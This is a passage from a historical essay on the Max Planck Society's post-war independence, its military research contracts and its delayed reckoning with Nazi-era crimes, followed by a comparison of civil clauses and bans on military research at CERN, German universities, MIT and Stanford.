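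The Königstein Agreement of 1949 extended this idea to all eleven West German states. The states kept their authority over research and shared the cost of institutes of more than regional importance, including those of the Max Planck Society. The Society received the money as a block grant and could decide how to divide it among its institutes. The federal government began to contribute in the 1950s and became a regular funder under an agreement in 1964. The Society's budget grew from an initial 17 million marks to 454 million in 1971, according to Kolboske and colleagues.

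The new constitution of May 1949 declared research and teaching free. The constitution of 1919 had also guaranteed the freedom of science, but that guarantee did not protect Haber's staff in 1933, because the Enabling Act that March allowed Hitler's government to pass laws that broke the constitution. The 1949 guarantee was stronger because it bound the legislature, and from 1951 a constitutional court could strike down laws that violated it. It also helped that no later government tried to abolish the court.

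### Was public money safer than mixed money?

The Max Planck Society chose its own directors and research fields, and no ministry wrote its statutes, as one had for the Kaiser Wilhelm Society in 1937. It had this independence even though it lived almost entirely on public money. Harnack had wanted private donors and the state to balance each other, and by his reasoning the Max Planck Society should have been less independent than the Kaiser Wilhelm Society of 1911.

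The old Society's finances suggest the state's share of the budget was never a good measure of independence. Balcar reports Hachtmann's estimates that this share was 34 percent in 1924, 84 percent in 1936, 70 percent in 1938 and 59 percent in 1944. The share fell after 1936, but nothing suggests that the Society was freer in 1944 than it had been in 1936. By 1944 its industrial donors wanted much the same things as the government.

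A single funder's ability to attach conditions to its money seems to matter more. In 1933 one Prussian official could frighten the General Administration by threatening to send in a commissioner. After 1949 eleven state governments, led by different parties, jointly funded the Society. A minister who wanted to punish an institute would have had to persuade the other states, and the block grant made it hard to single out that institute's money. This arrangement was closer to what Harnack wanted than his own scheme was, because the states competed and often disagreed.

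But the block grant also moved the say in negotiations with funders from the institutes to the General Administration, the Society's head office. So each institute depended more on the head office, even as the Max Planck Society as a whole became more independent of the state.

The best test of this independence came in April 1957, when Hahn, who was still president, and 17 other scientists published the Göttingen Declaration. It opposed Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's plan to give the West German army nuclear weapons, and the signatories refused to help make, test or use them. Adenauer was furious, partly because he was in the middle of an election campaign. He called several of the signatories to a meeting and issued a joint statement with them to calm the dispute. But Hahn remained president until 1960, and the Society's budget kept growing. Under Hitler, by contrast, the Ministry of Education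 had banned its employees from attending a memorial for Haber.

This is good evidence that the Society's leaders could criticise the government, but the physicists were not taking an enormous risk. They signed as individuals, much of the public agreed with them, and they asked for more support for civilian nuclear energy, which the government was happy to give. They also kept quiet about the fact that civilian reactors produce plutonium, although one of them, Otto Haxel, had said in 1952 that this inevitably made every nuclear power station a factory for nuclear explosives.

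Reunification in 1990 was a more difficult test because politicians pressed the Society to undertake an expensive expansion. They wanted it to have as many institutes in the east, relative to population, as in the west. It founded 18 there within a decade and cut one in ten posts in the west. Kocka finds that the Society accepted political influence over where the new institutes went, but insisted on choosing their subjects and directors and took over almost no existing East German institutes. He was speaking at the Society's 75th anniversary, an occasion that invites praise, but he had also led the independent research programme on its history. His account suggests that governments could steer the Society's growth without making its scientific decisions.

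Havemann's case fits this picture much less well. In February 1950 he published an article in an East Berlin newspaper attacking American plans for a hydrogen bomb. He was still a department head at Haber's old institute in West Berlin, which had not yet joined the Max Planck Society. The West Berlin authorities dismissed him and banned him from the building. Havemann was also a member of the East German parliament, so he was not an ordinary critic. Still, the authorities in a democratic city had removed a scientist for political reasons from an institute that was first purged 17 years earlier. The physicists who opposed Adenauer's nuclear plans in 1957, by contrast, kept their jobs.

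### The same people and the same story

Kocka describes the Max Planck Society's first decade as above all "a continuation of the KWG" (the Kaiser Wilhelm Society). Its leading scientists were mostly the same men. Heisenberg kept the physics institute. Richard Kuhn, whose group had discovered the nerve agent soman, kept his institute in Heidelberg and became a vice-president. Adolf Butenandt, whose institute had helped with Verschuer's blood project, succeeded Hahn as president in 1960. Hugo Spatz and Julius Hallervorden continued to work at the institute for brain research, and no court tried them for their use of murdered patients' brains.

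Verschuer was an exception. His former colleagues defended him but could not keep him as a director after his work with Mengele. He became a professor in Münster instead. Kolboske and colleagues find that the Max Planck Society put loyalty and its reputation first, and that individuals very rarely faced consequences.

Telschow kept his position although he, unlike Glum, had been a Nazi Party member. Glum wanted his old job back and supported a plan that would have broken up the Society. Telschow had newspapers reprint articles from 1933 in which Glum had welcomed Hitler's government, and this ruined Glum's chances of returning.

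Directors also kept the power to decide what their institutes studied and whom they hired, though the Max Planck Society placed useful limits on the Harnack principle. In 1949 it ended lifelong directorships and set a normal retirement age of 68, which gave it a regular chance to close an institute or change its field. From 1964 its rules allowed several directors to run an institute together.

The leaders also held to their account of the past. In June 1945 Planck told an Allied commission that the Society had promoted basic research throughout the war, "undeterred" by the war's demands, and had remained completely independent under Hitler. This was false, as the Society's weapons research alone shows. Planck may have partly believed it, but it was also convenient to tell the Allies. It became more so once the British decided to leave basic research free, because scientists could then protect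 their institutes by describing their past work as basic research. Balcar notes that the Kaiser Wilhelm Society had never been an organisation for basic research, though the Max Planck Society gradually became one. The false account therefore helped to shape this change, and also helped to delay a proper investigation until the 1990s.

### The ban on military research

On 29 April 1946 the Control Council passed Law No. 25, which banned nuclear research, applied research for military purposes, and any basic research of a "purely or essentially" military nature. Institutes needed permission to work and had to send the Allies a technical report every four months. The physicist Walther Bothe and his staff in Heidelberg could not do any research for about two years, and at first could not enter their building.

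After the Federal Republic was founded, its states took over much of the supervision. The Max Planck Society lobbied against the ban, and the Allies lifted it in May 1955, when West Germany regained most of its sovereignty and joined NATO. But even during the occupation, the Allies had assigned their own military projects to some of the Society's institutes.

The new West German Defence Ministry had more money than it could spend, because the Allies had dismantled much of the arms industry. At the end of 1956 it offered the Max Planck Society seven million marks. *Politische und ethische Herausforderungen der Forschung*, by Brandt, Klassen and colleagues in a 2024 history of the Society, describes how the Society's leaders took the money but asked the government to pay it through the Interior Ministry, with no military conditions. This protected the Society's research and its image, since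 the public would not see that the money came from the Defence Ministry.

Franz Josef Strauss, the defence minister, tried again in 1960, after Hahn had retired. This time the leaders discussed the matter at length. An internal paper warned that military secrecy would greatly restrict scientific freedom. Butenandt worried about how accepting the money would look and about relations with eastern Europe. Kuhn was more interested and suggested that one percent of the defence budget could go to basic research, as he said it did in Switzerland. Brandt and colleagues calculate that this would have been 117 million marks, more than the Society's whole income in 1961.

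In July 1962 the Society and two other scientific organisations proposed that the ministry set up its own institute for secret work, where their scientists could go for up to five years. The ministry disliked the idea because it thought military research worked better alongside civilian research. The ministry also failed to get a permanent seat in the Max Planck Society's senate, an important refusal given how the National Socialist official Rudolf Mentzel had used his seat in the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's senate.

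The Max Planck Society never refused military work on principle. Each institute could decide for itself, and the General Administration kept no list of military projects. Many records are missing, but Brandt and colleagues find more than 40 Defence Ministry contracts at Max Planck Institutes. The first known contract, in December 1955, was for a study of soldiers' food. Others dealt with radiation protection, non-magnetic steel for ships and the eyesight of pilots. The Aerodynamic Research Institute in Göttingen also tested models of a transport plane and a missile for private arms companies. Most of the ministry's projects lasted two or three years and involved small groups. No department worked only for the military, whereas whole institutes had done so in the Kaiser Wilhelm Society.

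The longest and most troubling project ran from 1962 to 1991 at the institute for immunobiology in Freiburg, which studied a bacterial toxin that can make soldiers too sick to fight for a week or two. The researchers looked for ways to detect the toxin and protect people against it, but they also found a better way to produce it than the American army's laboratory at Fort Detrick had. This was clearly dual-use research, and it received very little public attention.

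A shorter project attracted much more attention. In February 1970 students in Munich revealed that the Max Planck Institute for Psychiatry was studying the nerve gas soman for the Defence Ministry. The director, Gerd Peters, said the aim was to find an antidote. The students replied that an antidote would also be useful to an army that wanted to use the gas. Haber's mask designers had faced much the same problem in 1915. The institute's junior scientists voted against military contracts, and the institute gave up the project in April. Carl Wurster, a vice-president of the Society, wanted institutes to seek approval for military contracts, but the Society did not adopt this rule.

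The staff had less influence over general policy. In 1983 people at 34 of the Society's 57 institutes joined appeals against new American nuclear missiles in West Germany. The General Administration considered legal action against those who had named their institutes, but dropped the idea after more than 800 employees signed one newspaper advertisement. None of these protests dealt with the military contracts at the protesters' own institutes.

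In 2005 Ulrich Gösele, a director at the institute for microstructure physics in Halle, hosted a conference on military uses of nanotechnology, including armour-piercing ammunition. His fellow director Jürgen Kirschner objected publicly and cited Haber's gas research as a warning. The Society set up a working group, and in 2010 its senate adopted guidelines for researchers on assessing and reducing the risks of their work. The guidelines do not commit anyone to civilian research, unlike the civil clauses at some German universities.

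### How much was design?

The institutes in the Soviet zone are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They came from the same Society and shared its tradition of strong directors. In July 1947 the authorities there began to merge them into the German Academy of Sciences in Berlin, which answered to the Soviet military administration and later to the ruling communist party. The comparison is imperfect because the Society had moved most of its best institutes west, but it suggests the kind of state around an institute mattered much more than its inherited structure. Balcar also thinks the Society would probably not have survived, even as the Max Planck Society, without the Cold War.

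The Society's independence after 1945 depended on more than democracy. The old Society had lived in a democracy from 1919 to 1933, and by Planck's own account it had quietly stayed in touch with the Defence Ministry throughout. After 1945, nine years of Allied controls broke this habit, and defeat made military work embarrassing, which it had not been after 1918. The Defence Ministry could also turn to the Fraunhofer Society, an applied research organisation that needed the money and set up institutes almost entirely for military work. Nobody knows how firmly the Max Planck Society would have resisted if the ministry had had no alternative.

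Design probably explains more about why the independence lasted. Shared funding, block grants and a senate without a Defence Ministry seat were all deliberate choices that still protected the Society after the occupation ended. But the occupying powers had demanded some of this independence, and the states agreed to share the costs partly because none could afford the institutes alone.

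## Why did it take fifty years to investigate the Society's past?

For its first fifty years the Max Planck Society celebrated its predecessor's founding in 1911 instead of its own, with anniversaries in 1951, 1961 and 1986. In his 1961 speech Adolf Butenandt, president since 1960, spent three sentences on the National Socialist period. He regretted the "irretrievable losses" of respected scholars after 1933, but did not say who had driven them out or that most were Jewish. He then claimed that the old Society's principle of keeping its distance from the state had proved itself in those years. Kraft, Renn and colleagues, in *Selbstverständnis, Selbstdarstellung und Vergangenheitspolitik* (2024), find that Hubert Markl was the first president to question this tradition, in 1998.

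### Who had reasons to keep quiet?

At the end of the war, 36 of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's 76 scientific members, who included its directors, belonged to the National Socialist party. The Max Planck Society kept most of them and appointed more former party members, including seven of its ten new members in 1952. Their number began to fall only in 1969, as the older men retired. The last of them, Heinz Staab, became president in 1984 and retired as a scientist in 1996. Party membership is a crude measure of who had something to hide, since Staab was 19 when the war ended.

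Butenandt had more to hide. He had falsely told the denazification authorities that the Nazi Party had never admitted him, and his institute had helped with Verschuer's blood project. He remained president until 1972.

Another explanation, offered by the Max Planck Society, is that it founded so many new institutes in the 1950s and 1960s that its members came to feel they belonged to a new organisation with little connection to the old one. This may be true of younger scientists, but it doesn't explain what the Society's leaders did at anniversaries. They were happy to claim the old Society's Nobel Prizes, and seemed to treat only the years after 1933 as another organisation's history.

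The people most likely to contradict them had mostly not come back. Kraft and colleagues cite the historian Michael Schüring, who found no case in which the General Administration approached expelled staff on its own initiative to help with a compensation claim. It turned down 19 of the 37 expelled scientists or relatives who applied to it. It paid the other 18, but 14 of them only after a legal settlement.

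Universities were not much more willing than the Max Planck Society to examine their past, but in the mid-1960s students began to confront professors about the Nazi years. Between 1964 and 1966 seven universities held public lectures on their own history under Hitler. The Society did nothing similar, probably in part because its institutes had so few students to question their scientists. One of its directors, the biologist Georg Melchers, spoke in the Tübingen series but did not mention that Karin Magnussen had received the eyes of people murdered at Auschwitz, which he had known since 1949.

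The first public accusation came in 1972, when a newspaper run by Scientology, which campaigns against psychiatry, accused the Max Planck Institute for Psychiatry of having accepted the brains of murdered children. The articles mixed facts with invented horrors, and the Max Planck Society sued. Gerd Peters, the institute's director, and Edith Zerbin-Rüdin, Ernst Rüdin's daughter, swore that the institute had no connection with the "euthanasia" killings. Zerbin-Rüdin added that her father had protested against them. The Munich court believed both without consulting a historian. Later research found that Rüdin had refused to support asylum directors who wanted to protest. The Max Planck Society had won with false testimony, and Kraft and colleagues think the victory made its leaders even less willing to look into the matter.

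### Outsiders and the archive

In 1973 the Max Planck Society decided to set up its own archive instead of giving its files to the Federal Archive, which had asked for them. This preserved the records but also let the Society decide who could read them.

In 1983 Götz Aly asked to see Julius Hallervorden's personnel file. The General Administration falsely replied that air raids had destroyed the part from before 1945. It also refused him the patient files at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt, although the institute's director, Wolf Singer, was willing to show them. Aly got access only in May 1984, after the office of Hesse's data protection commissioner issued a legal opinion that the files were indispensable for historical research. He used them to identify the 33 children from Brandenburg.

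Benno Müller-Hill, a geneticist in Cologne, had similar trouble with *Tödliche Wissenschaft* (*Murderous Science*), his 1984 book on scientists and the Nazi murders. He had interviewed Butenandt in 1981, but Butenandt would not let him print the interview. Müller-Hill also wanted to describe a 1943 experiment in which two Kaiser Wilhelm scientists, Hans Nachtsheim and Gerhard Ruhenstroth-Bauer, put six children with epilepsy into a low-pressure chamber. He cut the passage after Ruhenstroth-Bauer and a daughter of Nachtsheim threatened to sue. The General Administration had declined to pay for Ruhenstroth-Bauer's lawyer but had advised him to hire one, and it had asked the publisher when the book would appear.

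In October 1985 Müller-Hill suggested a memorial plaque for the building in Dahlem that had housed the anthropology institute. The building by then belonged to the Free University of Berlin, whose chancellor asked the Max Planck Society to help agree on a text. In July 1986 the Society's secretary general, Dietrich Ranft, replied in a confidential letter that such a plaque would be "problematic". The university did not want to act alone and dropped the idea.

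In September 1987 a group of researchers that included Aly put up a plaque at their own expense. The university replaced it with an official one in June 1988, and the Max Planck Society did not attend the unveiling. The text that Heim and colleagues reproduce names Fischer, Verschuer and Mengele, and ends with the sentence "Scientists are responsible for the content and consequences of their scientific work." The Max Planck Society delayed the plaque by about two years but could not stop it, because it did not own the building and Müller-Hill had already published the facts.

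### The burial of 1990

Aly had also told Staab in 1984 that the Frankfurt institute still kept slides of the murdered children's brains, and that somebody seemed to be using the files. He proposed destroying the slides out of respect for the victims and moving the files to the archive. Eckart Henning, the archive's director, advised against it, writing that the collection still served for "scientific demonstration purposes". Although Aly needed the files to prove that the institute had knowingly acquired victims' brains, Henning wrote that the Max Planck Society should reject the claim until someone proved it beyond doubt.

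The slides stayed in the collection until 1989. That January, German television reported that the universities of Tübingen and Heidelberg held specimens from victims of the National Socialists. After protests in Israel, Chancellor Helmut Kohl told the states to search their universities' collections, and Bavaria asked the Max Planck Society to search its own. Tübingen appointed an independent commission, while the Max Planck Society gave the job to Henning.

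Henning wanted to destroy the victims' files along with the slides. Staab and the institute directors overruled him, and historians could hardly have identified the victims without those files. But nobody tried to identify them at the time. According to Weindling and colleagues, Henning thought it would take too long and lead to awkward discussions about diagnoses and causes of death. The Frankfurt institute removed everything from 1933 to 1945, while the psychiatric institute in Munich removed only what it considered suspicious.

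Early on 21 February 1990, two representatives of the Max Planck Society and cemetery officials buried the specimens at the Waldfriedhof in Munich. The Max Planck Society's *Historical project on victim research* puts the number at around 150,000, from about 4,000 people. At a memorial ceremony three months later, Staab said that "individual scientists" had apparently violated basic ethical rules. The organisers had not invited any victims' associations, and the gravestone named neither the institutes nor the perpetrators. Aly himself had at first wanted these specimens destroyed, and the burial did take them out of use, but it was also meant to close the subject.

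### How the 1997 commission worked

In the 1990s, German companies and banks began to open their records to independent historians. More of the Max Planck Society's directors came from abroad, and Kraft and colleagues think this made the old attitude harder to maintain. Butenandt died in 1995. The next year Markl, a biologist, became the first president from outside the organisation.

Markl set up the commission in 1997 with the approval of the senate and the administrative council. Its stated aim, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *History of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society in the National Socialist Era*, was to publish the findings "without any constraints or institutional bias". Two outside historians, Reinhard Rürup and Wolfgang Schieder, led the commission. Seven of its other ten members worked at Max Planck Institutes, so insiders were in the majority. But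 the commission hired external historians to do the research, and they began a five-year programme in 1999.

The Max Planck Society paid for the programme and made all its documents available, according to the Society's *Processing the past*. The Society counted 19 books and 28 preprints from the programme (Max Planck Society, 2010).

An inquiry is normally suspect when the body under investigation pays for it. The best evidence that the funding did not compromise this one is that the historians reached damning conclusions about the Kaiser Wilhelm Society and examined Butenandt by name. They also published their work, so other historians could check it against the same files.

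The funder's influence is easier to see in what the programme left undone, because a sponsor can decide when funding ends even if it cannot censor a book. Paul Weindling, who sat on the commission, objected to its closure in 2004 before anyone had written a full history of the psychiatric institute. He has an obvious interest in the matter, and he also blames the programme's research director for moving the focus to the anthropology institute.

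Heim and colleagues report that some members of the Max Planck Society accused the programme of "fouling its own nest". Matthias Weber, the psychiatric institute's archivist, criticised the programme in a medical journal. Kraft and colleagues find that the members as a whole took in only some of its results.

The most serious failure was that nobody told the commission about brain slides found in the archive. In April 2001 the archive received some of Hallervorden's papers from a neurological institute in Frankfurt, and staff found about 100 slides among them. Henning mentioned the slides to his superior in June. He and Georg Kreutzberg, a director of the psychiatric institute, inspected them in July and saw no urgent need to act, even after Henning conceded that three might come from "euthanasia" victims. The commission's historians had the right to see everything in the archive, but they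 could not ask for slides they did not know about.

### What Markl admitted

At the programme's opening conference in 1999, Müller-Hill proposed that the Max Planck Society invite the last surviving twins from Mengele's experiments and apologise to them. The Society did so in Berlin on 7 June 2001, by which time the slides were already in its archive.

Markl told the survivors that the Kaiser Wilhelm Society had tolerated or even supported research that nothing could justify morally, and that "at least in a few areas" it had put itself at the service of a criminal regime. He said the Max Planck Society saw itself as the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's descendant and therefore had to accept responsibility for that society's guilt. Markl said that only the guilty can really ask for pardon, but he asked the survivors to forgive those who had never asked. He also apologised that the Max Planck Society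 had done too little for too long to uncover this history.

Markl now blamed the institution, whereas Staab had blamed individuals in 1990. But the phrase "a few areas" was cautious, and the commission's historians later went much further.

### The search for the names

In 2015 Heinz Wässle, a retired director of the brain research institute, came across the slides from 2001 in the archive. An inspection of the psychiatric institute the next year turned up more specimens, from people whom its staff had marked as suspected victims around 1990. The Max Planck Society set up a new commission, this time of its own directors and officials, but again gave the research to independent historians, who started in 2017. The broadcaster DW reported a budget of 1.5 million euros over three years, and by 2025 the cost had reached 5 million.

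The project's database went online in June 2025, according to the Leopoldina's *Brain research at institutes of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society*. It extends well beyond the two institutes, covering 30,250 victims of medical crimes under National Socialism, and about 16,000 of the entries are public. The Max Planck Society reports that the institutes added brains or tissue from at least 1,350 "euthanasia" victims to their collections. The researchers also traced specimens from 314 other people, such as prisoners of war and forced labourers. The Max Planck Institute for Brain Research's *Never Forget* now counts 58 children killed at Brandenburg on the day Aly studied, and at least 40 whose brains went to Hallervorden.

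The historians planned to finish in 2026 with two studies and two memorial books. The Max Planck Society could only then begin to plan a second burial, this time working with relatives and victims' associations.

### What the delay cost

Some of the damage from the delay was permanent. Butenandt never answered the accusations in public, and the Max Planck Institute of Biochemistry's *The Present of the Past* notes that important documents from his wartime institute are missing. Historians could show that he knew of human experiments but not that he took part in them. An inquiry in the 1960s could at least have questioned him and his assistants. Scientists kept using victims' brains, probably into the 1970s. Most of the murdered children's parents must have died before anyone could tell them what had happened to the bodies.

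The Max Planck Society was harmed too. Heim and colleagues argue that its reluctance further damaged its reputation. It also had to search its collections a second time because it had rushed the first search.

### Do such inquiries come only when they are safe?

A sceptic could say that the commission proves very little, because it began two years after Butenandt's death and one year after the last former party member retired. On this view, institutions investigate themselves only once nobody responsible can lose anything by it, and then take credit for their honesty.

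The dates mostly support the sceptic. But Ruhenstroth-Bauer, who had kept his experiment out of Müller-Hill's book, was still alive in 2001. The Max Planck Institute of Biochemistry, which he had helped to found, confronted him with the new research and banned him from the building when he showed no regret, a mild penalty 58 years after the experiment. The inquiry also threatened people who had committed no crimes under Hitler but had since handled the subject badly, some of whom were still in office. That probably helps explain why the slides stayed hidden.

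Kraft and colleagues have since named these officials and described their conduct in a history that the Max Planck Society commissioned. So a late inquiry can still correct a false account, give families an answer and embarrass the living, but it is much less useful as a deterrent. A scientist who asked for victims' brains in 1940 had little to fear from a commission in 1997. Even then, no rule obliged the Max Planck Society to appoint one, so the inquiry depended on a willing president.

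## Can a ban on military research keep an institute civilian?

The 1997 inquiry came too late to change anything the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's scientists did. A ban on military research works earlier, if it works at all, because it rules out contracts before an army offers them, but how well it holds depends mostly on who can repeal it.

### CERN's treaty

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has an unusually strong ban on military research because the ban is part of its founding treaty. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available.

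To change this, the CERN Council, in which each member state has one vote, would have to recommend an amendment, and every member state would then have to accept it in writing. A single government can therefore keep the ban in place even if all the others want to change it, whereas appointing or dismissing a director-general takes only two-thirds of the member states. One set of amendments that the Council recommended in December 1967 did not come into force until January 1971.

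The Kaiser Wilhelm Society had no such protection when a ministry rewrote its statutes in 1937.

In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), a collection by opponents of military research at civilian institutions, the physicist John Ellis describes how CERN applies its ban. CERN's cooperation agreements with non-member countries allow joint results to be used only for non-military purposes. Ellis recalls a visit to a possible partner that ended early when the hosts mentioned their work on military lasers. CERN also turned away an institute that worked on ballistic missiles. Some of CERN's partners do military research, but a fence separates those groups from the civilian ones. Ellis admits that CERN can't easily check what each of its roughly 12,000 outside researchers does.

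The treaty protects some of the six decisions that make up independence much better than others. It fixes the general research agenda and the duty to publish, and it forbids staff to take instructions from any government. But the member states set the budget, choose the director-general and influence who may work there. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's Council decided not to renew cooperation agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes that expired in 2024. CERN also cannot control how others use its results, since any army can read what it publishes.

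CERN is also an easy case. Particle physics has few direct military uses, and a government that wants weapons research can do it more cheaply at home, so no member has had much reason to test the ban. A treaty may not restrain a state determined to break it. The German army, for example, used gas at Ypres despite the Hague Conventions.

### German civil clauses

A German university's civil clause is much easier to change. According to Altmann and colleagues, the first dates from 1946, when the occupying powers banned military research at the Technical University of Berlin, which had worked on the V2 rocket. The university's senate reaffirmed the ban in 1991. The nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe received a clause in 1956, after the Allies pressed Adenauer's government. The University of Bremen adopted its own in 1986 without such pressure, and Böhm (2026), in *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen*,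 calls it the first German university to do so.

By February 2025, 76 universities had a clause, according to Science|Business' *Germany slowly rethinks defence and security research* (2025). *Zeitenwende?* (Rieck, 2024), a paper for the conservative Konrad Adenauer Foundation, put the number at about 60. Many clauses also rule out defence funding and cooperation with military bodies, and some supporters want them to cover events and internships too.

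Most universities adopted their clauses after long discussions among researchers, students and administrative staff in committees and senates. At Frankfurt the students also voted on it. Some states went further and wrote a clause into their higher education laws, but the clauses did not always last. Lower Saxony's ran from 1993 to 2002 and North Rhine-Westphalia's from 2014 to 2019.

Enforcement is the weak point of such bans. Germany's constitution guarantees freedom of research to individual scientists as well as universities. A joint committee of the German Research Foundation and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, has warned that some clauses may violate this guarantee, depending on their wording and legal status. If so, a university could probably refuse to sponsor military research but might not be able to stop a professor who insisted on doing it.

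### How Kassel changed its clause

The University of Kassel's clause committed research and teaching to exclusively peaceful aims and civilian purposes. In July 2026 its senate debated a replacement for almost four hours, with protesters at times audible from outside, before postponing the decision. The proposed text, printed in Universität Kassel's *publik* (2026), would commit the university to preserving peace, avoiding war and strengthening democracy. Researchers would be expected to be aware of how hard it is to separate civilian from potentially military uses, and the university promises to support them with an "orderly procedure". The text would no longer limit them to civilian purposes.

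The university held two discussions for its own members in October. Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026), a statement by staff who opposed the change, reports that 82 percent of students who voted in a ballot wanted to keep the clause. Hundreds of employees, including nearly 50 professors, signed a petition. The senate changed the clause anyway on 4 November, according to dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026).

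Stephan Theobald, a hydraulic engineer and the senate's spokesman, gave his personal reasons in Universität Kassel's podcast *Zivilklausel*. He said people inside and outside the university had read the old clause as a ban, although it could only be an appeal because the constitution lets researchers choose their own subjects. He added that the same freedom would protect him if a future minister told him to stop studying climate change.

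This is a good argument against overstating what the clause could do. But if people believed it was a ban, it probably discouraged some military projects, so removing it could matter even if nobody's legal rights changed. The staff group had proposed strengthening the clause instead. Zivile Uni Kassel's *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel* asked for an elected ethics commission, independent of the president and the senate, whose decisions would bind the university. That would have answered the complaint that the clause had no force, but it would also have made a constitutional challenge more likely.

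The clause did at least make the university argue about military research in public for several months, whereas in 1914 the German army needed only Haber's agreement.

Bremen tried to make its clause harder to repeal. After repeated disputes about cooperation with arms companies, the state wrote it into its higher education act in 2015. The university can no longer drop the clause on its own, but the state parliament can. The Christian Democrats (CDU) proposed this in 2024, and the Social Democrats, Greens and Left voted it down that December. On 3 December 2026 the CDU and the liberal FDP announced that they would try to have the courts strike it down. Böhm reports that Henrike Müller, the Green politician who introduced the 2015 proposal and is now the state's science minister, also wants to abolish it.

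### Pressure from above and from inside

Most of this pressure followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. At DESY, a national accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, it came from the laboratory's own directors. DESY's guiding principles commit it to peaceful research, and it had allowed no work for military purposes at its large X-ray source. In June 2024 the directors asked whether this policy was still appropriate. Some staff agreed with them, while others started a petition against any change. By February 2025 the directors had sketched a plan that would allow some security research while keeping DESY's core civilian, and were setting up a working group to examine it.

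Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, argues in the collection by Altmann and colleagues that military work would drive away foreign partners and that secrecy would restrict access to the laboratory. He adds that some staff had joined because DESY did no military work. His point about partners is strongest for countries outside NATO. Russia, for example, paid about 27 percent of the construction costs of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser that DESY operates, though the war in Ukraine had already damaged that cooperation.

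Germany's research minister, Dorothee Bär, told the Reuters reporter Rinke in 2025 that she was "fundamentally in favour of reconsidering" civil clauses. She said that Germany could not accept restrictions on research if it wanted to maintain peace, and that the clauses were holding back some start-ups. But she left the decision to institutions and researchers.

A Bavarian law that took effect in August 2024 prohibits civil clauses and allows Germany and its NATO allies to use research results for military purposes. Under the law, universities should cooperate with the armed forces, and must do so when the army asks and the state's science ministry finds it necessary for national security. According to Science|Business, no Bavarian university had a civil clause, so the prohibition was mainly a precaution.

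A trade union and many other plaintiffs challenged the law. In the *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), the Bavarian Constitutional Court struck down the cooperation requirement because only the federal parliament may legislate on defence. It did not decide whether a federal law could compel universities to cooperate.

The ban on civil clauses survived for a procedural reason. The plaintiffs argued that it violated the universities' right to govern themselves, but the court held that only a holder of that right could make this claim, and none of the plaintiffs was a university or faculty. Bavaria's government defended the law as a "ban on a ban" that protected individual researchers. The court broadly accepted this argument about individual freedom, according to the *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3.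 März 2026* (2026). The court added that the law does not allow the army to take other people's results without permission.

The case shows that a scientist who wants to work for the army can invoke academic freedom against the university, while a university that wants to stay civilian can invoke it against the state. The Bavarian law clearly reduces an institute's independence, because it takes away the institute's power to set a general limit on its own research.

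The German Rectors' Conference (HRK), which represents 272 universities, took a more cautious position on 28 April 2026. Its *On security-related research and development at universities* (2026) defended each university's right to decide for itself. Where a civil clause conflicts with security research, it recommended an open, university-wide discussion to reaffirm shared values "against the backdrop of a changing geopolitical landscape". It didn't ask universities to repeal their clauses, though this wording hardly encourages keeping them. It also suggested shared sites where willing researchers could do work that needs more secrecy than a normal campus allows.

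The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), which combines a university with the former nuclear research centre and its clause of 1956, has moved further. In its position paper on security research, KIT plans to expand its security-related robotics and to build a centre for drones and drone defence with two Fraunhofer institutes. Direct participation in defence research remains "in principle voluntary". In *A conversation still in motion*, KIT's president, Hesthaven (2026), writes that KIT will not build weapons and that the main change is its willingness to discuss military uses of research it already does. This may be true of the older work, but a new drone centre changes the research itself.

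The Max Planck Society has not chosen between these approaches. Its president said in *80 years since Hiroshima* (Cramer, 2025) that it does not discriminate against colleagues who want to do defence-related projects or against those who refuse. He asked whether the Society should seek money from the defence budget, stay largely out of defence research or set up new groups on conflict and ethics. This continues the Society's post-war practice of letting institutes decide case by case.

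### Moving the work elsewhere

Another way to keep a university civilian is to separate it from its military laboratories, as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford University did around 1970. The historian Stuart Leslie describes both cases in *The Cold War and American Science* (1993).

MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, founded by the engineer Charles Stark Draper, designed guidance systems for the Apollo moon landings and for the Navy's submarine-launched missiles, including Poseidon, which could carry several warheads aimed at different targets. During the Vietnam War, students and some of the faculty demanded that MIT stop its weapons work and turn the laboratory's skills to civilian problems. Many of them did not want MIT to just get rid of the laboratory, because the same people would build the same missiles somewhere else.

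In 1969 MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a review panel under William Pounds, the dean of the management school. The panel recommended keeping the laboratory and gradually shifting its balance towards civilian research. This would have been closer to what the protesters wanted, but civilian agencies did not offer enough money to replace the military contracts. In May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would give up the laboratory, by then named after Draper, and it became an independent non-profit company in 1973.

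The Draper Laboratory kept its main military customer and later worked on guidance for the Navy's Trident missiles. MIT kept the Lincoln Laboratory, which was at least as large and did air defence and other military research off campus. The separation therefore removed one controversial laboratory from MIT but left the university with a great deal of defence money.

At Stanford the main target was the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation that the university's trustees had founded in 1946. The Defense Department was a major client, and some of SRI's work concerned chemical weapons and counterinsurgency in Southeast Asia. In April 1969 students spent nine days occupying the university's Applied Electronics Laboratory, which did classified research on electronic warfare. They wanted Stanford to control SRI more closely so that the university could stop this kind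 of work.

The trustees decided to sever ties instead. SRI became independent in 1970 and agreed to pay Stanford a small share of its later revenue. The university ended classified research on campus, and some of the secret electronics work moved to SRI. The Defense Department remained one of SRI's largest clients.

In both cases the university became more civilian and the military work went on. Separation works quite well for protecting a university's openness, with no secret theses or locked corridors. But the protesters wanted less weapons research, and separation probably made that harder to achieve, because students and professors lost what influence they had over the laboratories.

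### Did military money redirect physics?

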